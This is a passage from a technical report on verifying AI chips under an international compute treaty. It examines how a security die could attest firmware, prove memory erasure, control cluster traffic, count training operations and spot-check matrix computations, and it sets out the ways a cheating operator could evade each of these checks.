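Nvidia's GPUs already sign reports about their own firmware as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's code and data from the company that runs the server. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia gives each GPU a unique secret during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key, so a change in that firmware changes the key. The report contains 64 measurements. The customer's software compares them with reference values from one Nvidia service and uses another to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

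The key, the measuring code and the reference values therefore all come from Nvidia. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University couldn't establish which processor inside the GPU produces the report, because an Nvidia talk named one and Nvidia's patents named another. A customer who trusts Nvidia but not the cloud company can reasonably accept this, but a verifying state that doesn't trust Nvidia would gain little if an audited die added its own signature to the report.

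Blackwell extends the protection to several GPUs at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts traffic over both PCIe and NVLink and checks the GPU's report together with one from the host processor. According to NVIDIA, a GPU that passes the check isn't available for work until the user or the control software marks it as ready. In a treaty, the inspected state would control that step, unless the security die took it over.

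Physical access is still a weak point. In 2025, researchers showed that inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory could defeat confidential computing on widely used processors.

Confidential computing can even make the compute die harder for the security die to inspect. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the address range through which a host reaches an H100's control registers. With confidential computing off, about 8% of the positions returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 returned a value that was neither zero nor an error code. The firewall that hides these registers from the host would also hide them from a security die on the same link. Petrie and Aarne point out that confidential computing also stops other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. Kernels can arrive encrypted too, so a security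 die without the keys would be hashing ciphertext.

Petrie and Aarne mention that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on ways to use these features to record how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys in the host processor and GPU sign a record of the software and data. Petrie and Aarne think such records may be secure enough for domestic regulation, but probably not against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access. A developer could also run other software without recording it.

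### Timing the compute die

Another way to detect altered code is to measure how quickly the chip answers. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) tested this on an Nvidia A100. A trusted program on the host sends the GPU a random challenge. The GPU runs a test program that computes a checksum of its own code, starting from the challenge, and the host program checks both the checksum and the time it took.

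The test program keeps all the GPU's processing units and registers busy, so any extra work should delay the answer. If the GPU passes, the test program checks the hash of the user's program and starts it directly, so an attacker can't substitute another program in between.

The best version took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and expected about 0.5% of honest runs to exceed it. They then added one no-op instruction to the program's 428-instruction loop. The average time rose to 0.4977 seconds, and even the minimum, 0.4966 seconds, exceeded the limit.

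That version had a known weakness. An attacker could keep a clean copy of the test program in memory and compute the checksum from it while running an altered copy. To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues made the program rewrite some of its own instructions as it ran. The GPU then had to keep reloading instructions, which cut its speed to 75% of peak and left idle time that an attacker could use. Another version recovered the lost speed, but an AMD server processor needed more than eight minutes to compute the correct answer, which the group considered impractical.

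A security die would be well placed to run the test, because it is next to the compute die and has its own clock. But it would struggle to calculate the correct answers. The AMD processor took 21.6 seconds to calculate them even for the simplest version of the test, and a security die would be much slower. The verifying state could instead prepare challenges and answers in advance and load them, encrypted, into the security die.

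The method also assumes that the GPU's hardware can be trusted and that the verifier knows its exact clock speed. If the compute die ran 1% faster than declared, it would finish the altered program in 0.4928 seconds, sooner than a die running the original at the declared speed. A maker could also build in a special circuit to compute the checksum. Ivanov and colleagues trust the GPU's driver too, but the operator of a treaty-monitored chip could replace it.

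If the compute die's silicon is sound and the operator has altered only the code, the security die can provide useful evidence about whether the compute die is running approved firmware. It can check the firmware before the compute die starts and use timing tests afterwards to look for changes. If the maker has altered the silicon, the compute die can pass all these checks and still run different code.

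### Why a memory read is second-hand

The security die cannot rely on reading the compute die's memory to confirm that it has been cleared. The security die can reach HBM only through the compute die's memory controller, the circuit that finds the requested data, and that controller could return zeros for an area that still holds a model.

Nvidia's GPUs can already wipe memory on command. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 checks signatures on these commands to prevent tampering, but that some of the signals that coordinate the wiping had no protection. Protecting those signals would help against a malicious host, but an untrusted compute die could still send a protected message that falsely reports the memory as clear.

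Petrie and Aarne leave this problem open. In their research plan, they ask, "Are there ways to increase confidence in PCIe reads of HBM?" They also ask how hard it would be to fake a complete record of a computation if the memory reads were false but the network traffic was genuine. They raise the possibility of putting the guarantee processor in the HBM, which inspectors would then also have to check.

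### Proof of erasure

The security die can avoid the unreliable read by filling the memory with new data and testing whether the compute die has kept all of it. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed this idea in 2010 for cheap devices without security hardware. Applied to an accelerator with 192 GB of memory, it could work like this:

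1. The security die generates 192 GB of unpredictable data and sends it to the compute die.
2. The compute die stores the data, overwriting whatever was there before.
3. The security die sends a secret key.
4. The compute die uses the key to compute a keyed hash of all the data and returns the result.
5. The security die compares the result with its own.

The compute die must not receive the key until all the data has arrived. If it had the key from the start, it could update the hash as the data arrived and then discard the data. The security die knows the key in advance, so it can compute the hash this way without storing the 192 GB. The key also has to affect the calculation from the first byte. Otherwise the compute die could reduce the data to a short ordinary hash, discard the data, and combine that hash with the key at the end.

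A compute die that keeps 10 GB of an old model has no room for 10 GB of the new data. It can't compress the new data to make space, because that data is unpredictable and has no patterns to exploit. It can only guess what is missing. The chance of guessing n missing bits is 1 in 2^n, so guessing even 16 missing bytes is practically impossible.

This test relies on the compute die's limited storage. The code that computes the hash can't produce the right answer unless the data is still available, so the test works even if neither that code nor the memory controller can be trusted.

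Sending the data takes 1.5 seconds at 128 GB per second, the PCIe figure for an H100, or 3 seconds if that figure combines both directions, as quoted PCIe speeds often do. The compute die can then read the data back from HBM at 3 terabytes per second in less than a tenth of a second, although hashing it may take longer. The security die is more likely to be the bottleneck. If it could generate and hash only 1 GB per second, the test would take just over three minutes, which is acceptable between jobs that last for hours.

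*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first practical comparison of these protocols. It found them feasible on small devices, although slow ones took several seconds, and none was best in all conditions. An accelerator has far more memory than those devices, but its connection to that memory is also much faster.

### A known ceiling and no outside help

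The test works only if the security die has the correct figure for the most data the compute die could store. Suppose the package contains eight memory stacks, declared as 24 GB each but actually 36 GB each. The compute die could pass a test sized for the declared 192 GB and keep 96 GB of old data, because the real total is 288 GB. To rule this out, inspectors would have to check the memory stacks in a sample of packages, which is much easier than understanding the compute die's circuits.

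The compute die has some memory of its own. Based on figures from Ivanov and colleagues, an A100's registers hold about 28 MB, and its caches hold more. A die could use this space to preserve a secret key or a small program during the test, but not a large model. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so a maker could hide less than 1.7 GB of it in an H100, even if all 80 billion transistors were memory cells.

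Passing the test therefore shows that almost nothing remains of a large model in the package. It is much weaker evidence about firmware. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that Perito and Tsudik regard erasure as a form of attestation, because a device with a completely erased memory can't contain malware. But a small program could stay hidden in the compute die's caches, and overwriting can't remove any malicious functions built into its circuits.

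If the security die's power switch also controls the HBM, the security die can clear the memory more simply by switching off the package for long enough. This erases the HBM whatever the compute die does. Inspectors would have to make sure that the package contained no hidden battery or large permanent memory. A treaty could require this shutdown between jobs and use proof of erasure as an occasional check.

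Neither method works if the compute die can send the old data elsewhere first. At NVLink's full 900 GB per second, it could move 192 GB to another accelerator in about a fifth of a second, pass the test and then retrieve the data. It could also leave the old data in place and have the other accelerator store the new data and compute the hash. Some later protocols time a series of quick questions and answers to detect a distant helper, but a signal takes only about 10 nanoseconds to reach an accelerator one metre away and return.

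Testing every accelerator in a rack at the same time would prevent the operator from hiding the model on another accelerator in that rack, but the operator could still save it to the host's memory or a disk and reload it for the next job. To rule this out, the security die would have to block or check everything that enters or leaves the compute die, including during the test.

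## Can the security die control traffic that the compute die routes?

Claims 4 and 5 limit clusters to 1,000 chips and training runs to 10^26 operations. Both depend on control over traffic, as the erasure test did. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and a chip cut off from the others can't contribute to their model, whatever it computes. To limit a cluster, the security die therefore needs to control where the compute die's results go, but it doesn't need to understand the compute die's work.

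In the simplest arrangement, the security die sits beside the data path and can't control the traffic. It receives only the copy that the compute die sends it, which may be incomplete. If an accelerator exchanges data with 1,500 others, the compute die can send copies of the traffic with 900 of them and omit the rest. Even an accurate copy may arrive too late for the security die to prevent a forbidden transfer, though it could still report it.

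### The interlock

An interlock is a component on the data path. The compute die's outgoing wires end at the interlock, which has its own wires to the outside. An untrusted compute die can still control which wire it uses and what it sends, but it can't bypass the interlock unless it has another wire to the outside.

Petrie and Aarne argue that the accelerator can then remain a black box, because its inner workings and whether it is trustworthy matter less. They therefore expect the design to be easier to adapt to new accelerators and to require less information from their designers. The argument suits a closed compute die well, because inspectors can examine the interlock and the package wiring instead of the die's 80 billion transistors.

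However, the black-box argument applies to where data goes, not to what the accelerator computes. Viewed alone, each accelerator in a large training run may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications.

An interlock built into the accelerator die would be as closed as the rest of the die. A separate chiplet avoids this, but the compute die's maker has to route every external link through it.

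The network card, which Petrie and Aarne prefer for work by third parties, carries traffic to the wider network but not NVLink traffic, so the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack can exchange data without using one. A treaty could accept this by counting whole racks, of which 13 hold 936 accelerators and 14 hold 1,008. Inspectors would then have to make sure that no NVLink cable left a rack.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

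The chips in a permitted cluster still have to communicate at full speed, over cables and switches that the operator controls. Petrie and Aarne propose encrypting this traffic so that only members of the cluster can read it. With the security die acting as their guarantee processor, the procedure has seven steps:

1. The operator declares which chips are in the cluster and which of them will send data to which others.
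2. Each security die works out from this declaration where its own chip will send data.
3. It gets the recipients' public keys, either from a local table or from an outside authority. The authority can also approve the cluster and limit its bandwidth or running time.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuit on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
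6. Each recipient decrypts the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the decryption circuit on its incoming path.

To enforce claim 4, the authority in step 3 would refuse any declaration with more than 1,000 chips. If the operator then plugged in an extra chip, it would receive only data it couldn't decrypt. Anything it sent would fail the authenticity check, and the other chips' interlocks would discard it. The compute dies never hold the session keys, so they can't give the keys to an outsider.

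The authority would also have to prevent overlapping declarations, because a chip that belonged to two clusters of 1,000 could pass data between them. For the same reason, each chip should clear its memory before moving to another cluster.

Some network switches add up data from many chips as it passes through, which reduces traffic. They can't do this with encrypted data, so Petrie and Aarne would give these switches their own guarantee processors, which inspectors would also have to check.

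Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. But an attacker who extracts the keys from one security die can decrypt the traffic of every chip that sends data to it. The attacker could then pass that traffic to any number of outside chips. Petrie and Aarne list such bridges between supposedly separate clusters among the likely attacks.

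### How much traffic must the interlock handle?

The difficulty is speed. Petrie and Aarne assume AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and reveals any alteration, and estimate its cost at about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers, so encrypting its HBM traffic would take

3 × 10^12 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 11%

of its computing power. Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the HBM bandwidth by mistake, but the result they give, 0.5%, is correct for 128 GB per second.

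The table also includes the current generation, using NVIDIA's listed specifications for its Rubin GPU. The Rubin percentages are calculated assuming the same 75 operations per byte and the GPU's 8-bit speed of 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second.

| Link | H100 bandwidth | Share of H100 compute to encrypt | Rubin bandwidth | Share of Rubin compute to encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 TB/s | 11% | 19.2 TB/s | 8% |
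| NVLink | 0.9 TB/s | 3% | 3 TB/s | 1.3% |
| PCIe (H100) or network (Rubin) | 0.128 TB/s | 0.5% | 0.45 TB/s | 0.2% |

NVLink bandwidth has grown with each generation. Blackwell, which came between these two, had 1.8 TB per second, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Rubin's listed figures are lower than those the hardware news site Wccftech reported earlier, which were 22 TB per second for HBM and 3.6 TB per second for NVLink.

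The percentages fall because computing power has grown faster than bandwidth, but this doesn't help a small security die, which has to process the traffic with its own circuits. Encrypting Rubin's HBM traffic would take about 1.4 × 10^15 operations per second, nearly three-quarters of an H100's capacity. Encrypting its NVLink traffic would take about 11% of that capacity.

Claims 4 and 5 don't require the most expensive part, which is encrypting the data sent to HBM. That data stays in the package, so the interlock can leave it unencrypted if inspectors confirm that the memory stacks have no other outside connection. The interlock does have to cover the connection to the host, which is much faster than it used to be. In a Rubin machine, the host processor and its two GPUs communicate at 1.8 TB per second.

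Dedicated encryption circuits also need far less silicon and power than the 75-operation estimate suggests. With AES-GCM, such a circuit can do most of its work before the data arrives, so it adds almost no delay. Network cards already encrypt 100 GB per second this way. But Rubin's NVLink carries 15 to 30 times as much, depending on whether NVIDIA's figure combines both directions. An interlock that fast would probably need a recent manufacturing process, whereas inspectors can examine chips made with an old process much more reliably.

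For an interlock that can't encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking a random sample of the data. The sender attaches a signature to every block, but only those chosen by a secret schedule are real. The receiver checks a smaller random selection of the real ones. This takes much less work but leaves the data readable. An outside chip could follow the whole training run and insert some of its own results into unchecked blocks, so sampling wouldn't reliably enforce the limit of 1,000.

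### Checks inside the interposer

Another option is to spread the checks across the interposer, which already carries the signals between dies. Most interposers contain only wiring, but an active interposer also has transistors. In *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) proposed putting the security circuits in an active interposer. A trusted factory could make the interposer on an older process, while the processor chiplets came from the open market and might contain Trojans or run malicious code.

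A fuller 2020 version of the design connects 64 small Arm cores, on four chiplets, to four memory chiplets. A monitor in front of each memory chiplet checks every request's sender, its address, and whether it is a read or a write, and blocks any request that no rule explicitly allows. The interposer labels each request by the port it came through, so a chiplet can't send requests under another chiplet's identity.

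The monitor can also stop a core from writing a particular secret value, such as an encryption key, to shared memory. But it compares the data with a stored value, so a malicious core could evade the rule by first altering the key in a reversible way. The rule would be even less useful for detecting gradients, the proposed changes to a model's weights, because nobody knows their values in advance.

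Adding the monitors increased the critical delay, which limits the clock speed, by 1.13%, power use by 12.95% and circuit area by 9.18%, but the dies didn't have to be larger. These figures come from detailed layouts, while the security tests were simulations. Each monitor held 16 rules of each type, and each time the number of rules doubled, most of the overheads roughly doubled too.

Nabeel and colleagues also considered putting the security circuits on a separate chiplet, as the AI proposal would. All traffic between dies would then have to pass through that chiplet, which they warned could limit bandwidth. In 2020 they called the chiplet a bottleneck and added that the system's builder would have to trust both it and the interposer. An active interposer avoids the bottleneck by checking traffic at many ports, but treaty inspectors would have to audit its circuits too.

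This design assumes that whoever assembles and operates the system is trustworthy, such as a government agency that buys untrusted chiplets for its own computers. Under a treaty, the operator is the party under suspicion, so the interposer would also need a tamper-resistant enclosure and trustworthy assembly.

*Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) later extended the checks to processors that keep their own copies of shared data. These processors exchange "coherence" messages so that no core uses an outdated copy. The design places a checker at each point where a chiplet or memory controller connects to the interposer's network. The checker compares each packet's sender, destination, message type and address with a table of permissions for 64 regions of memory.

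In simulations of a 64-core system, the checks slowed programs by about 4% on average. The worst case was 27%, for a program that often fetched data from outside its cache. AI accelerators also move large amounts of data to and from memory, so the checks may slow them by more than 4%. The simulated interposer was also slow. It ran at 250 megahertz, and its widest links could each carry about 4 GB per second, less than 1% of the H100's NVLink bandwidth.

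The same project found an attack that the 2020 design would miss. A program on one chiplet writes to chosen memory addresses. Each write triggers a routine announcement to the other chiplets, and a Trojan on one of them reads a 1 or a 0 from the address. This is a covert channel, a way to communicate through something not intended for communication. It carried 4.22 megabits (about half a megabyte) per second without breaking any memory access rule. Chacon and colleagues blocked it by withholding announcements from chiplets that had no permission to use the memory being written to.

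### Counting operations across a cluster

Claim 5 requires a running total of operations, which is harder to keep than a limit on the number of chips. Several chips may contribute to one model, and an operator could describe parts of a single large run as separate small ones. Petrie and colleagues list limits on total training compute among the possible uses of flexHEG, and Petrie and Aarne work out how interlocks could keep the count:

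1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to erase its stored data.
2. The accelerator's interlock creates a new session number and starts that session's count at zero.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its entire log, which lists the operations performed by every accelerator that could have influenced the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log. For those already listed, it keeps the higher count.

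The interlocks must list each accelerator separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If B reported only a total of 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's 2,000 operations are already in its log, so it adds only B's 1,000.

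The log takes 28 bytes per accelerator, or 28 kilobytes for a cluster of 1,000 and about 30 megabytes for a million. When data leaves the cluster, the interlock can sign the log as a certificate of how much computation went into that data.

An operator could try to erase a model's history by exporting the model and bringing it back as ordinary training data. To prevent this, the interlock records a hash of all data that comes in from outside. An auditor can then confirm that they have inspected the data, or the treaty can require that the operator registered its hash months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. The interlock could freely admit small amounts of unexplained data, as long as it tracked the total.

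All of this depends on an accurate count of the operations on the interlock's own accelerator, which the interlock may not be able to measure. Petrie and Aarne assume it has this count, perhaps from performance counters, the kernels the accelerator runs, or its power use. But an untrusted compute die can falsify its counter or run kernels other than the ones it reports. If every compute die in a cluster reports one-ninth of its work, the interlocks will combine the false counts correctly and produce a total that is one-ninth of the true figure.

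A safer method is to assume that each accelerator works at full speed whenever it is on. The security die can measure how long the accelerator is on with its own clock and multiply that time by the accelerator's maximum speed. The result overstates the work of an honest operator whose chips are often idle, but a dishonest compute die can't reduce it. The verifying state still needs a reliable figure for the maximum speed, since a maker could hide extra arithmetic units. Power use would give a rough upper limit.

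A limit on the number of chips can also become outdated quickly. At maximum 8-bit speed, 1,000 Rubin GPUs would reach 10^26 operations in 66 days, compared with three years for the slower chips in the sample claims. Actual training is well below maximum speed, but claim 4 still gives claim 5 little support unless the treaty counts each fast chip as several slower ones.

### Exits and leaks

The encrypted cluster and the operation count both fail if data can leave through a link that the interlock doesn't cover. Anyone could read that data, and its transfer would not be logged. According to Petrie and Aarne, an NVL72 system has NVLink connections, a network between racks, a second network for storage and the internet, and a third for managing the machines. Inspectors would have to trace every connection from the compute die, including test ports.

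Even when the interlock covers every link, some information can leak. The compute die can vary the timing, size or destination of permitted messages, and the operator can observe these patterns without decrypting anything. The compute die can also vary its power use, which the operator can measure from outside. The interlock can remove some traffic patterns by sending packets of equal size at fixed times and filling the gaps with dummy data, but this wastes bandwidth. It can't stop the compute die from hiding data in the cluster's legitimate output, such as answers to users, so the treaty would also have to limit the amount of output.

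Suppose each chip in a cluster of 1,000 can leak 1 MB per second, about one three-millionth of Rubin's NVLink bandwidth. The operator wants to combine this cluster with several others to train a trillion-parameter model. In conventional training, the clusters exchange gradients after every step. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradients are 2 TB. The cluster can leak 1 GB per second, so each exchange takes 2,000 seconds. If each step takes 5 seconds to compute, the chips are idle more than 99% of the time.

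On these numbers, a leak of 1 MB per second looks harmless if the clusters exchange gradients after every step, but newer training methods don't require this.

### Low-communication training

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) trains one model on several groups of chips with slow connections between them. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, each group trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, H. The groups then average their changes to the weights and use the result to update every copy. This cuts the traffic between groups by roughly a factor of H.

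*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, goes further. Its groups send the model in fragments at different times, which spreads out the traffic, and they keep training while they wait for updates. A central program combines whichever updates have arrived, so a slow or broken connection doesn't stop the other groups. Compressing each number in an update from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error on unseen data by only 0.09%, while compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

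With 4-bit numbers, the 2 TB in the example shrinks to 500 GB. The operator could divide this into 100 fragments of 5 GB and exchange one during each step. A leak that is far too slow for conventional training can send a fragment in 5 seconds, which is as long as the step itself takes. The clusters could therefore train at nearly full speed, provided they also receive updates at the same rate.

Training this way doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. In Google's tests, a model with 2 billion parameters trained in eight groups averaged 64.9 on text benchmarks, compared with 64.5 for one trained conventionally on the same 1.3 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Sixteen groups did slightly worse in a shorter test. Sixteen clusters of 1,000 chips would match the 16,000 Meta used for Llama 3.

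Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is at most about 0.6 GB per second, less than the 1 GB per second that the example cluster leaks.

A trillion-parameter model would be more than 80 times larger, and exchanging each fragment only once in 100 steps might reduce its quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes a tradeoff in which groups communicate less but lose quality when they combine their updates. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* notes that the exchanges still need a lot of bandwidth and are vulnerable to slow or failed workers, although its method reduces both problems. A cheating state might still accept a somewhat worse model.

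Low-communication training also weakens one of the defences suggested by Petrie and Aarne, who thought that delaying outside data by even a few seconds might stop an operator from combining clusters that run at the same time. Google's method already lets updates arrive a couple of steps late, which is about 10 seconds with 5-second steps, so the delay would have to be much longer to be useful.

A stricter limit on leaks would be more effective. To keep the clusters in the example to one full exchange a day, the treaty would have to limit each chip to about 6 kilobytes per second, including its legitimate output. That is roughly 1,000 English words per second, which may be enough for a chatbot but not for a service that generates video. The covert channel that Chacon and colleagues found is about 90 times faster than this limit. If researchers find ways to train with fewer exchanges, the two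 states will have to agree on a lower limit and update the audited firmware to enforce it.

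## Can the security die check which computation was run?

An interlock can record everything that enters and leaves the compute die, but the record doesn't show whether the outputs came from the declared job. The sixth sample claim is that the declared job ran as declared, and the seventh is that no other job ran. The security die can check claim 6 fairly well, because checking an answer often takes much less computation than producing it. The same checks provide very little evidence for claim 7, because a compute die can run the declared job correctly and also run another.

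### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) studied a trusted chip, made in an old factory, that checks the work of a fast, untrusted chip made in an advanced one. (An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular task.) The fast chip may contain any Trojan. It must return a proof of correctness with each result.

Their system, Zebra, uses an interactive proof, in which the checker asks unpredictable questions and the fast chip has to give consistent answers. In outline:

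1. The designers write the computation as layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime number.
2. The fast chip returns its output. The checker condenses the output into one number by fitting a polynomial through the output values and evaluating it at a random point.
3. Through a series of short questions and answers, the two chips reduce the claim about this number to a claim about a similar number for the previous layer.
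4. They repeat this until they reach the inputs. The checker knows the inputs, so it can calculate the last number itself.

The method works because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. If the output is wrong, the fast chip almost always has to make a false claim about each earlier layer, and the last false claim doesn't match the inputs. The probability that a wrong output passes is less than

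ε = (⌈log₂ |y|⌉ + 5d log₂ G) / |F|

where |y| is the number of output values, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in each layer and |F| the prime. For 20 layers of about a million operations, a million outputs and a prime near 2^61, ε is below one in 10^15. This holds however much computing power the fast chip has.

Checking the proof takes little computation, but producing it takes a lot. In earlier systems, the prover had to do at least 100,000 times the work of the original computation. Wahby and colleagues therefore compared the resources used by both chips together with those needed to run everything on a trusted chip. Zebra did better when the two chips' manufacturing processes were more than a decade apart and the computation was naturally a series of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. The gain was about 2 to 3 times for large number-theoretic transforms,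 which are relatives of the Fourier transform, and about 2 times for several hundred simultaneous elliptic-curve multiplications, a common operation in cryptography.

Zebra also needed a trusted party to prepare data for the checker and deliver it regularly on hard drives. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) called this assumption "preposterous" and presented a successor, Giraffe. Giraffe counts this preparation as overhead and breaks even when a job contains about 30 identical sub-computations on different data. With enough sub-computations, its prover does only about ten times the work of the original job. But Giraffe still needs a large technology gap.

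A security die made on an old process would provide that gap, and neural networks mostly add and multiply. However, they normally use rounded numbers, not whole numbers modulo a prime, and some of their steps involve comparisons or exponentials, which take many operations to express in this form. The operator of an AI data centre would also compare the cost with that of an accelerator that produces no proofs. Doing ten times the work for every job would be unacceptable, but proving a random 1% of the work would add only about 10%.

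An AI package also breaks one of Zebra's main assumptions, that the fast chip is isolated from everything except the checker. A compute die exchanges data with its memory, the host and other accelerators. Outside help can't make a false proof pass as long as the checker's random choices stay secret, although Wahby and colleagues warn that messages leaked from one pair of chips might help another pair's fast chip cheat. The bigger problem is that the compute die can send out the results of other work. Zebra's isolated chip can't do this, and its user only needs correct answers, but under a treaty the extra computation could be the violation.

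### Checking a matrix product

A much simpler method covers most of the arithmetic in AI. Suppose the compute die claims that C = AB, where A, B and C are matrices with n rows and n columns. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s how to check this without repeating the multiplication. The checker picks a random vector v, which is a list of n numbers, and tests whether

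A(Bv) = Cv

If C is correct, the two sides are equal. If C is wrong, at least one row of C − AB contains a non-zero number. When the checker picks the numbers in v at random modulo a prime p, the chance that multiplying that row by v gives zero is at most 1/p.

The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices A and B takes about 2n³ operations. The check takes three matrix-vector products of about 2n² operations each, so it needs n/3 times fewer operations. For n = 8,192, that is about 400 million instead of 1.1 trillion, or some 2,700 times fewer.

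Even so, a small security die couldn't check every product. At 10^15 operations per second, the compute die finishes a product of this size in about 1.1 milliseconds. To keep up, the security die would need about 3.7 × 10^11 operations per second, roughly a third of the speed of a modern server processor. It would also have to receive A, B and C, which together take about 400 MB at 2 bytes per number, so it would need about 370 GB per second, nearly three times the H100's PCIe bandwidth. Checking a random 1% of products would reduce both requirements a hundredfold.

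In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), a trusted module records the exact bytes of A and B, freezes the claimed C, and only then picks the secret vector v. This order matters because a dishonest compute die that had the vector in advance could introduce errors that cancel out. For example, if v started with 2 and 1, the die could add 1 to the first number in a row of C and subtract 2 from the second without changing Cv.

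The security die also has to verify that A and B belong to the declared job. In the simplest arrangement, it gets them from the compute die, which could send matrices from a fictitious job, just as it could falsify a memory read. To guard against this, the security die can compare the weights with a hash of the declared model, and the first inputs and last outputs with the traffic through the interlock. Between these two ends of the computation, the inputs to each product have to follow from the result of the previous one. If the compute die must commit to hashes of all these matrices beforehand, the security die can check this for randomly chosen products.

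Some of those links involve more than multiplication. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also checks the exponentials that language models use to relate each part of a text to the others. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the checker can raise each claimed value to a secret power, multiply the results, and test them all with a single logarithm.

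In one paper's experiments, a protected part of an Intel server processor checked the work of an untrusted Nvidia H20 GPU. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, the pair produced the first token of an answer 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as the protected processor alone. A system that used cryptographic proofs was about a hundred times slower than this one. But according to figures quoted in the paper, the H20 can do more than 100 times as much arithmetic as a server processor, so checking everything wastes most of the GPU's speed. A security die would be weaker than the Intel processor and would have to check only a sample of the work.

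### Rounding errors

AI chips round their results at many points in a calculation, so even a correct C usually differs slightly from the exact product. One solution is to run the model with whole numbers, for which the check is exact. Another is to allow a small tolerance.

Chen and colleagues take the numbers in v from a normal distribution and accept C if the largest difference between the two sides is no more than a tolerance ε. The chance of accepting a wrong C is at most

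2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where σ is the size of the error in the worst row and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error 100 times the tolerance has at most a 0.8% chance of passing one test, and about one chance in two million of passing three. An error the same size as the tolerance could pass a single test 68% of the time.

The tolerance therefore has to be tight. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets it at three times the rounding error measured on the device. One corrupted product had an error of 2.01 × 10⁻³, more than three times the tolerance of 6.06 × 10⁻⁴. But under a treaty, a rigged compute die could calculate less accurately while inspectors measured its rounding error, which would loosen the tolerance.

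Predicting the rounding exactly would be safer. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) explains that AI matrix units don't follow the usual floating-point standard and behave differently between vendors. The researchers fed the GPUs inputs that reveal how the hardware rounds, built software models from the results, and refined the models until every bit matched in tests on about 10 million random values. *Hawkeye* (2026) uses a similar approach to reproduce the matrix products of Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors. With such a model, the checker can recalculate a result and require an exact match.

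### Recomputing a random sample

Petrie and Aarne propose a method that works for any operation. The developer describes the workload as a "compute graph", a list of operations and the blocks of data they use. The guarantee processor then recomputes randomly chosen parts of the results. If it reached their target of matching one of a Blackwell chip's 192 processor blocks, it could recheck about 0.5% of the chip's work.

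That would be plenty for catching widespread cheating. The chance of catching at least one false result has the same form as the odds for sampled dies, with p now the fraction of results that are false and k the number of random samples:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the results are false, 5,000 samples catch at least one false result with probability 99.3%. The total number of results hardly matters, so 5,000 samples are enough for a day's work or a year's. If only 0.01% of the results are false, the probability falls to 39%.

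A sample can be as small as one number in C. Recomputing it uses one row of A and one column of B, and takes about 16,000 operations for n = 8,192. Checking 5,000 such numbers takes about 82 million operations, a fifth as many as one Freivalds check. But the Freivalds check can detect a single wrong number among the 67 million in C, while recomputing 5,000 numbers at random would almost certainly miss it.

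The compute die has to commit to all its results before the security die reveals which ones it will check. Otherwise the compute die could skip the work and calculate only the requested results. It can commit using a tree of hashes, which reduces millions of results to one short number but lets the security die check any of them later.

Sampling makes it hard to free up capacity by skipping declared work. If a compute die left out a fifth of its declared results, 20 samples would have a 98.8% chance of exposing it. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference (running finished models) and 20% for training, but uses all of it to train one model. Sampling would catch this quickly, because the compute dies never did most of the claimed inference.

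Petrie and Aarne estimate that the compute graph would require about 20 person-years of work to build a language for describing workloads and a system for checking them. In some models, the part of the network to be used is determined only at run time, so their developers would have to declare each operation as it happens. With 100,000 accelerators, the combined record would grow by about 1 GB per second, too much for each security die to store. Petrie and Aarne also warn that hidden state inside the accelerator could make the checks difficult if it affects the results.

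### Running a language model again

A verifier can also rerun whole responses from a language model. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider declares the model, the number format, the settings for choosing each token and the starting value of the random number generator. The verifier repeats the calculation and tests whether any differences look like ordinary numerical noise.
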